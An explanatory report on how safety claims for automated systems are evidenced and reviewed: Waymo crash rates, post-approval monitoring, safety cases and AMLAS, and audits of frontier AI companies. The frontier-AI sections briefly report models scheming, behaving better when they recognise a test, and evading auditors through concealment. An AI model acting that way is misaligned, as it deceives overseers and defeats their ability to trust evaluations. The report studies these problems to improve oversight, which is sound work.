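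### Waymo's crashes and the human baseline

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, covers 56.7 million miles. It compares the rates of eleven types of crash with human benchmarks, regardless of who was at fault. Human Progress lists reductions in injury crashes of 96 percent at intersections, 93 percent for single-vehicle crashes, 92 percent for pedestrians, and 82 percent each for cyclists and motorcyclists. Suspected serious injuries were 85 percent lower, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

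The human benchmark combines police-reported crashes with state figures for miles driven. To be comparable with Waymo's rate per car, it has to count the cars involved rather than the crashes. If 100 human crashes over 100 million miles involve 180 cars, the rate to use is 1.8 per million miles, not 1. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used this kind of rate in a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million miles. That study also corrected for vehicle type, road type and under-reporting, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

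Under-reporting matters because Waymo has to report minor crashes that human drivers often settle privately. If police learn of only two in three human injury crashes, the true human rate is 1.5 times the recorded one. An 80 percent reduction against the true rate would then be a 70 percent reduction against the recorded rate. An error in correcting for under-reporting would change the size of Waymo's advantage but could hardly explain all of it.

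Waymo's safety website gives enough information to estimate confidence intervals for a later, larger set of miles. Earlier in 2026, it listed the percentage reduction in crashes and the number avoided, which together give approximate crash counts. The intervals below treat the human benchmark as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.

| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
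|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 663 | 119 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injured pedestrian | 67 | 5 | 92% | 83–98% |
| Injured cyclist | 46 | 7 | 85% | 69–94% |
| Injured motorcyclist | 31 | 6 | 81% | 58–93% |
| Serious injury or worse | 38 | 3 | 92% | 77–98% |

In September 2026 Waymo again reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes, now over 271 million miles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

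The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar conclusion in July. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same places and years, as Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports. Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). IIHS is independent of Waymo, so its study is a valuable check on the method, but it adds little new driving experience because most of its Waymo miles must also be in the peer-reviewed study.

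Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92 percent fewer injury claims than the average human driver's, and 90 percent fewer than those of people driving the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance. The second comparison is fairer because part of a robotaxi's advantage could come from being a new car.

### Deaths, other makers and other cities

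The crash data do not yet show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used for American drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. Cars only as safe as human drivers would have a 54 percent chance of covering that distance without a death. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths, and a single death in Waymo's record would be compatible with a rate far below the human one or nearly twice as high. The national rate also includes rural roads, which differ greatly from the city streets where Waymo mostly operates.

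The fall in serious injuries is a reason to expect fewer deaths. But a rare fault that appears only at high speed could kill people while barely affecting the injury count. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that large differences in crash rates take fewer miles to confirm than small ones, and the same applies to differences in deaths.

One company's safety results are weak evidence about another's cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars from Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco. Waymo's cars crashed less often than the human benchmark over about a million driverless miles, while Cruise's crashed significantly more often over roughly three-quarters of a million. Both companies' cars drove in the same city under the same regulators, but with different software and sensors.

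Waymo's results vary by city. In the IIHS study, its crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent below in Los Angeles and 35 percent below in San Francisco, but above the human rate in Austin (Streetsblog USA, 2026). Some of this variation may be chance, because the overall rate implies only about 64 Waymo crashes across the four cities. Inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable may also explain some of it, according to Streetsblog USA. An authority in another city should treat this record as a reason to expect good results, but collect local data before relying on a particular figure.

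### What monitoring after approval can miss

Regulators often receive reports of harm without data on the amount of use, the *denominator* needed to calculate a rate. If a company's crash reports double while its mileage triples, its crash rate has fallen by a third. The crash reports that companies must file for automated vehicles in the United States do not include mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types, which can show that a relatively small share of a car's crashes happen at intersections, but not that the car crashes less often overall.

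Users notice false alarms more readily than misses. A specialist discovers the mistake when an eye-disease program refers a healthy patient, but if the program clears a patient with the disease, nobody may find out for years. A clinic can measure these misses only by having specialists examine some of the patients the program cleared. Given IDx-DR's results, a random sample of 300 cleared patients should contain about 10 with the disease. The person detector has the same problem, since nobody files an incident report when it misses a worker whom the arm does not touch.

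Developers may also change the software before anyone knows how well the old version worked. The MASAI results appeared three years after the last woman joined the trial, which tested version 1.7 of its AI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5 percent of cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, the shares were almost identical, at 44.5 and 45.0 percent. The update looks harmless and possibly helpful, but no trial has measured interval cancers among women screened with it. About four-fifths of Waymo's 271 million miles came after the 56.7 million in the peer-reviewed study, and the total combines many software versions.

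A bigger change justifies a new trial. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes another prospective study, which the maker of the eye-disease program ran at eight practices when it introduced a handheld camera that covers less of the retina. The paper describes the study as preregistered, but researchers registered the plan on 29 March 2023, after enrolling the first participants on 3 March.

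### The UK commission and when to reopen an approval

In Britain, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, set up a year earlier by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the main proposal to a learner driver's L-plates: hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and the maker would receive fuller authorisation only after demonstrating safety and performance in real use. Monitoring would continue for as long as the device is in service, and the public could look up safety information and incidents for each device.

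According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission also wants more regular performance reports, a process for manufacturers to report declining performance, fines for breaking the rules, and improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, through which people report problems with medicines and devices. It is concerned that many manufacturers put their own AI products in the lowest risk class, which leaves the products' risks and benefits poorly understood. According to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. It still has to put them into practice.

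*Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (Flashman, 2026) describes the Commission's recommendations as shifting some of the evidence-gathering to after a product reaches the market. The FDA is considering a similar shift for generative AI devices. This approach is reasonable only if hospitals record the cases a device misses as well as the alarms it raises, and someone defines in advance how much decline in performance is unacceptable.

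A sensible rule is to reopen an approval whenever new data would have changed the original decision. For the person detector, the manufacturer and the authority could agree to count misses over every 3 million entries, which 100 cells produce in about four months. A detector exactly at its limit of one miss per million entries would average three misses in that period. If seven misses trigger a review, this detector has a 3 percent chance of triggering one through bad luck, while a detector that misses five times as many people as allowed has a 99 percent chance. That 99 percent falls to 62 percent if workers report only half of the misses, and to almost zero if they report one in ten. The manufacturer therefore has to measure how many misses go unreported, for instance by checking a random sample of entries on video.

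Some events should trigger a review the first time they happen. If the detector misses a worker in a fire suit that its approval covers, one well-documented case is enough to question whether it can recognise that suit at all. A review should also follow when an assumption behind the approval, such as the number of entries per hour, stops being true, or when an update goes beyond the changes the authority accepted. Instead of withdrawing the product during the review, the authority can restrict the detector to conditions where the evidence still holds and require a light barrier elsewhere.

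## Combining the evidence and having it reviewed

Suppose the manufacturer of the person detector has a proof, a passed statistical test and a year of field records. A reviewer still has to decide whether these results together support the safety claim and where they leave gaps. Safety engineers use a *safety case* for this, which is a structured argument that the UN's driving rules require but machine builders rarely write.

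### How a safety case links evidence to a claim

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A safety case contains claims, evidence and arguments. The claim might be that the detector misses fewer than one worker in 10,000 in this factory, and the evidence might be a report that it handled 30,000 entries without a miss. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, in this case that the entries were independent and sampled at random from the factory, and that 30,000 is enough for 95 percent confidence.

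The top claim is usually too broad to test directly, so engineers break it down until evidence can support each part. Bloomfield and colleagues allow five kinds of step. An engineer can split a claim into parts, make a vague claim precise, replace a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object, calculate a value, or cite evidence. Each step needs a *side claim* that justifies it. For example, an engineer might split "the detector works in the factory's lighting" into five claims about five lighting conditions. The side claim is that no other lighting conditions occur there. The detector may still fail if the side claim is false, even if all five claims are true.

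A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of the case. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a video in which the detector misses a worker. An *undercutting* defeater removes the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. If the 30,000 entries turn out to involve only 30 people, the test no longer shows that the detector is good enough, though it may still be.

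### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a learned component's safety case while developing the component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains it with the example of a car's camera system that detects stop signs.

1. **Scope.** Engineers work out what the detector must do for the car to be safe. Once the car is within 80 metres of a stop sign on its path, the detector must find the sign in 95 percent of frames. It must report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 percent of frames and place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. This stage gives the argument its top claim, a description of the car and its surroundings, and the assumption that the engineers have identified the right safety requirements.
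2. **Model requirements.** Developers translate these needs into something they can measure on a model, here a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across listed levels of rain, fog, glare and damage. They hand over the requirements and a justification that a model meeting them will also meet the needs from stage 1.
3. **Data.** The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the photographs come from Germany, so developers remove signs that do not exist on British roads. They also add synthetic images because too few photographs show heavy rain. They hand over separate data for development, internal testing and verification, with a log of how they produced them and the results of their checks.
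4. **Training.** Developers hand over the model, the results of internal tests, and a log of their design choices and the reasons for them.
5. **Verification.** Testers who are independent of the developers try the model on data that played no part in development, and prove properties where they can. They hand over the results and a justification that the test data are adequate.
6. **Deployment.** The car's computer runs a compressed version of the model, so engineers repeat the tests on that computer. They hand over the results, a list of assumptions about the hardware and the inputs, and a plan for noticing when an assumption fails.

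The translation in stage 2 is easy to get wrong. Mean average precision combines missed signs and false detections in one score. A detector that reports no false signs but misses 10 percent of real ones can score 0.90, although stage 1 allows it to miss only 5 percent. Paterson and colleagues require developers to show that their threshold satisfies all the original requirements, and a reviewer should check that step. The verification data include many difficult cases by design, so the raw failure rate does not estimate the rate on the road.

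The stages form a loop. When a team applied AMLAS to a program that helps diagnose prostate cancer, clinical use revealed that the program could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the designers had not listed. The team then went back to the hazard analysis on which stage 1 is based.

Other teams have applied AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians, wildfire alerts and sepsis treatment. Their work shows that engineers can follow the method, but the teams did not compare the resulting decisions with those engineers would have made without it. Paterson and colleagues leave open how to define precise safety metrics and how to justify data requirements. They designed the method mainly for models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze, not for large language models.

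### A short safety case for the person detector

The detector's original safety claim takes about 3 million clean test entries to support. Suppose the manufacturer has collected only 30,000, about four months' worth from one cell. This is a defeater that no argument can remove, so the manufacturer changes the design and, with it, the claim. It adds the light barrier from the earlier example. The new top claim reads:

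> When a worker approaches the moving arm, the detector or the light barrier commands a stop before the worker can reach it. Within the listed operating domain, both fail to command a stop in time on the same approach fewer than 10⁻⁵ times per hour.

The argument multiplies 10 entries an hour by a miss rate of one in 10,000 and a 1 percent chance that the barrier has a design fault, which gives 10⁻⁵ per hour. Eight claims support it:

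| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Workers enter at most 10 times an hour | Field records from a counter at the door | Entries double in the busy season | Slow the arm when the count is too high |
| 2. The test entries resemble real ones | Random sample of entries from the factory | No recordings from the night shift | Record at night, or limit the claim to daytime |
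| 3. The detector misses fewer than one entry in 10,000 | Statistical test with 30,000 independent entries and no miss | The same 40 people account for most entries | Recruit more people and correct for repeats |
| 4. No listed clothing or posture hides a worker | Adversarial test | The testers had only one afternoon | Give a skilled team several weeks |
| 5. Slight camera noise does not hide a detected worker | Proof for sample images | The installed model stores its parameters in 8 bits | Repeat the proof for the installed model |
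| 6. The stop command comes in time, even if a worker stumbles | Simulation, checked with volunteers who fall onto mats | Real commands come later than simulated ones | Add the measured delay and a margin |
| 7. The barrier has at most a 1 percent chance of a design fault and negligible hardware failures | Inspection, proof and a hardware calculation | Both devices stop the arm through the same relay | Install separate relays |
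| 8. Claims 1 to 7 remain true in use | Field records | Nobody reports a miss that hurts no one | Review a random sample of video |

The side claim is that these eight claims together establish the top claim. A reviewer can test it by looking for a situation in which all eight are true and a worker still gets hurt. For example, a worker might be kneeling inside the cell, beyond the barrier, when a colleague restarts the arm. The top claim covers only people who approach a moving arm, so it can be true even if the cell is dangerous. The manufacturer can discover only through the hazard analysis that it needs another claim.

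Some defeaters have no good answer yet. Bloomfield and colleagues list common defeaters for learned sensors, with possible remedies. One such defeater is that performance measures from different tests are hard to compare and combine, and the only remedy they list for it is further research.

### Putting a figure on confidence

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method relies mainly on qualitative review. Reviewers search for defeaters and accept the case only when each one has an answer or leaves a doubt too small to matter. They may also calculate probabilities, but the purpose is to "explore assessments and tradeoffs, not deliver verdict", according to a 2024 presentation by the security company NCC Group.

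A case can be weak as a whole even when every part looks good. If a reviewer is 95 percent confident in each of the eight claims above, the 5 percent doubts add up to 40 percent, so confidence that all eight are true is at least 60 percent. If the doubts are independent, it is about 66 percent. To guarantee 95 percent confidence overall, the reviewer would need about 99.4 percent confidence in each claim.

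A *Bayesian network* can represent doubts with a common cause. Suppose a manufacturer has two arguments that its detector meets the limit, one from a laboratory test and one from a factory trial, and either would be enough. Both depend on the same labelling team, and the reviewer is 90 percent confident in the labels. Each argument has a 2 percent chance of being wrong if the labels are good and a 50 percent chance if they are bad, or 6.8 percent overall. Treating the arguments as independent gives a 0.5 percent chance that both are wrong, but the network gives 2.5 percent. The weakness of the method is that someone has to supply the probabilities. The reviewer may have no evidence for choosing between 50 and 80 percent as the chance that bad labels make each argument wrong, yet using 80 raises the chance that both are wrong from 2.5 to 6.4 percent.

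*Belief functions* let a reviewer leave part of her judgement open. She might assign 70 percent to "the claim is true", 10 percent to "the claim is false" and 20 percent to neither. The claim then has a range of 70 to 90 percent, which distinguishes missing evidence from evidence against it.

Combining belief functions can produce strange results, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed with a well-known example about medical diagnosis. In a version for the detector, one expert is 99 percent sure that a dirty lens caused a miss and 1 percent sure that a faulty cable did. Another is 99 percent sure that the worker's clothing caused it and 1 percent sure that the cable did. The standard rule discards every combination on which the experts disagree, so the combined result is 100 percent belief that the cable was to blame.

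Graydon and Holloway reviewed the proposed methods in a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), and found that the methods can give implausible results. They knew of little evidence that any of the methods would be trustworthy when used by working safety engineers. Proponents usually offered one example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study. A method could go wrong, for instance, by averaging confidence over the eight claims. Seven claims at 99 percent and one at zero would give 87 percent, even though the argument had failed.

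Defenders of quantification have since replied with simpler calculations, including the sum of doubts, which Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect. In the example where confidence in one claim is zero, the sum of doubts correctly leaves no guaranteed confidence. This answers the objection about implausible arithmetic, but not the objection about where the numbers come from. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* raises that second objection to Bayesian and belief-function methods, which depend on subjective confidence values.

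Rushby (2017) gives a practical reason to keep trying to measure confidence. Regulators accept less assurance where the risk is lower, but without some measure they cannot tell how much confidence they give up. Under the aviation software standard DO-178C, for example, developers of the most critical software must meet 71 objectives, 33 of them with independent checks. At the lowest level he lists, they must meet 26, 5 of them with independent checks. In interviews about methods for assessing confidence, practitioners preferred qualitative ones. A reasonable use of confidence figures is to find which doubt matters most and where more testing would help, but an approval should not depend on the overall figure alone.

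### Objections to safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer asked to show that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is. Leveson recommends that engineers look for ways the system could cause harm instead.

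The standard example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Contractors had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that their work on it had missed the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork.

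Defenders reply that the Nimrod case was a bad one, and that other methods suffer from the same bias. An engineer can also fill in a checklist with a favourable result in mind, and a checklist contains no argument for an outsider to attack. Feakins and colleagues call the failure "paper safety" and say that a good safety case should reflect real risk management, from the start of design until the system leaves service. Explicit defeaters are a more direct remedy because they make the search for faults part of the task, but they work only if someone has a motive to find them. If the manufacturer's team writes both the claims and the defeaters, it can choose defeaters it already knows how to answer. An outside team credited for every serious defeater would have better incentives.

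Haddon-Cave also recommended the name "risk case", to keep attention on what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's Ministry of Defence later considered risk cases and rejected them.

Nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases lead to better decisions. Accident records cannot easily settle the question because other things change when safety cases are introduced. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms in 1992, after the Piper Alpha disaster, but it also reorganised the regulator and changed other rules. A controlled experiment would be more informative. Researchers could plant known faults in the evidence for a system, give some reviewers a safety case and others the same evidence without one, and count how many faults each group finds.

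### The debate about frontier AI

AI developers have adopted the idea of safety cases faster than the methods behind it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their safety frameworks, and Britain's AI Security Institute has published several sketches of them. Feakins and colleagues object that this work focuses mostly on whether a finished model is safe to release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. They also criticise individual arguments, including a sketch that cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks but doesn't explain how the evidence supports it. Failed attacks in a test support such a claim only if the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, and the explanation would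 have to include this condition.

Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning supports their main point. Tests of the finished model could have suggested that shortcuts had become rarer, while the training records showed the mistake. But the comparison with aircraft is limited, because aircraft engineers can predict how a thicker wing spar will behave, whereas developers of language models often learn what a change in training has done only by testing the result. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason traditional safety cases are insufficient for AI. They add that a company may build a product on another firm's model, which can change without notice and invalidate the case. They propose linking claims to continuously updated measurements and storing verified cases in a registry.

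Feakins and colleagues outline an alternative for two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and deception by the model. Developers would first try to eliminate each hazard, then reduce what remains, and finally document who accepts the remaining risk. The paper's example of risk reduction is work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, which is a serious reason to doubt that this result shows a real reduction in scheming.

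Their answer to catastrophic risks is also incomplete. They note that even a tiny chance of an existential catastrophe makes the expected harm seem infinite. They suggest the British rule that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a developer stop reducing a risk when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the harm counts as infinite, no cost is disproportionate, so somebody still has to set a finite limit.

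Critics within AI safety also doubt the value of these documents. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who works on controlling AI systems, has warned of bad "epistemic effects" and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. Both sides oppose writing the conclusion first, so they disagree less than it seems. Habli co-wrote the critique and helped develop AMLAS, so he has a professional interest in the methods the critique recommends.

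### Who reviews the evidence

The manufacturer always reviews the system first, and has both the best access to it and the strongest motive to approve it. A notified body is more independent, but the manufacturer chooses it and pays its fees. A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties, but it may have few experts, as the EU's AI Office does. A private auditor can specialise in AI, but usually sees only what its contract with the developer allows.

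Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asks for two lines of support for safety software. *Production excellence* means the developer followed good practice from specification to testing. *Independent confidence-building* means other people check the finished product thoroughly. ONR's advisory study *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) found that the regulator's principles remain sound for machine learning but that its guidance needs interpretation. For example, the guidance calls for complete checking of the finished software, but nobody can check every image a camera might produce. Under one principle, designers should depend on human action as little as possible. This may rest on the assumption that machines are more reliable than people, which needs evidence when the machine has learned its task.

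The study also found that ONR's documents do not specify what each line of support should prove. They could mean that each is sufficient by itself, or that the independent team looks only for weak spots in the developer's case. As a result, a reviewer who finds a gap cannot tell how serious it is. A safety case would help because it links every check to a claim.

For the person detector, the AMLAS documentation could demonstrate production excellence, while an outside team records new entries, labels them and tests the installed detector. If the outside team used the manufacturer's labels, one labelling error could distort both the manufacturer's evidence and the outside team's results.

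### Assurance levels for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can justify. Its cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the audit can miss | Cost |
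|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, unredacted safety cases; interviews with staff | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
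| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and safety-related internal messages; any process or decision | Highly sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing; unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An auditor at AAL-1 might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that managers followed the release procedure. The level describes confidence in the auditor's conclusion, so a company could receive a high-assurance report that its safeguards are poor.

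Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if investment began soon.

One proposal is to have auditors examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. For example, an audit may establish that a public chatbot is well protected while staff use a more capable internal model with fewer safeguards. A later change to the chatbot's filters or tools can also make the finding obsolete. Under the proposal, each certificate would therefore list its assumptions and lapse when one of them no longer holds.

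### Payment, expertise and consent

An auditor that depends on a company for future work has a reason to please it, even if its fee does not depend on the result. In other industries, rules treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. If an audit firm's only clients were five leading AI companies that paid equally, each would provide 20 percent of its fees. The firm would need at least seven equally paying clients to stay within the 15 percent limit. Brundage and colleagues recommend urgently seeking alternatives to having the audited company pay, and would require another source of funds at AAL-3.

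The need for expertise creates a related conflict of interest, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and many own shares in those companies. Excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, but would let recent employees do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. They also propose that a non-profit body, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States, inspect the auditors. The government would give final approval to the body's standards. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or sell related services, and would benefit if audits became common.

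Most private audits also need the company's consent. The company can limit the auditor's time, withhold documents or reserve a right to block publication, as Anthropic did with METR's review. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts, and want auditors to draw negative conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. That would discourage refusals during an audit, but a company could still decline to have one. Only a law can remove that option, such as the one that gives the AI Office powers to demand access.

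Britain is trying to build the market for AI assurance first. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the government's technology department, DSIT, counted 524 companies that offered AI assurance, with outside auditors making up a relatively small part of the market. The government promised to convene a consortium that would work towards an AI assurance profession, write a skills framework and set up an innovation fund, which the law firm Burges Salmon puts at £11 million. By June 2026, BCS, the professional body for computing, was leading the work on professional standards, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*.

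A professional qualification can show that an auditor is competent, but it does not give the auditor access to a developer's records. According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), the consortium will also decide what information auditors need, and the options for providing it include technical access tools and government-backed guidelines on sharing information. Developers could ignore such guidelines unless a regulator, insurer or customer made an audit a condition of doing business.
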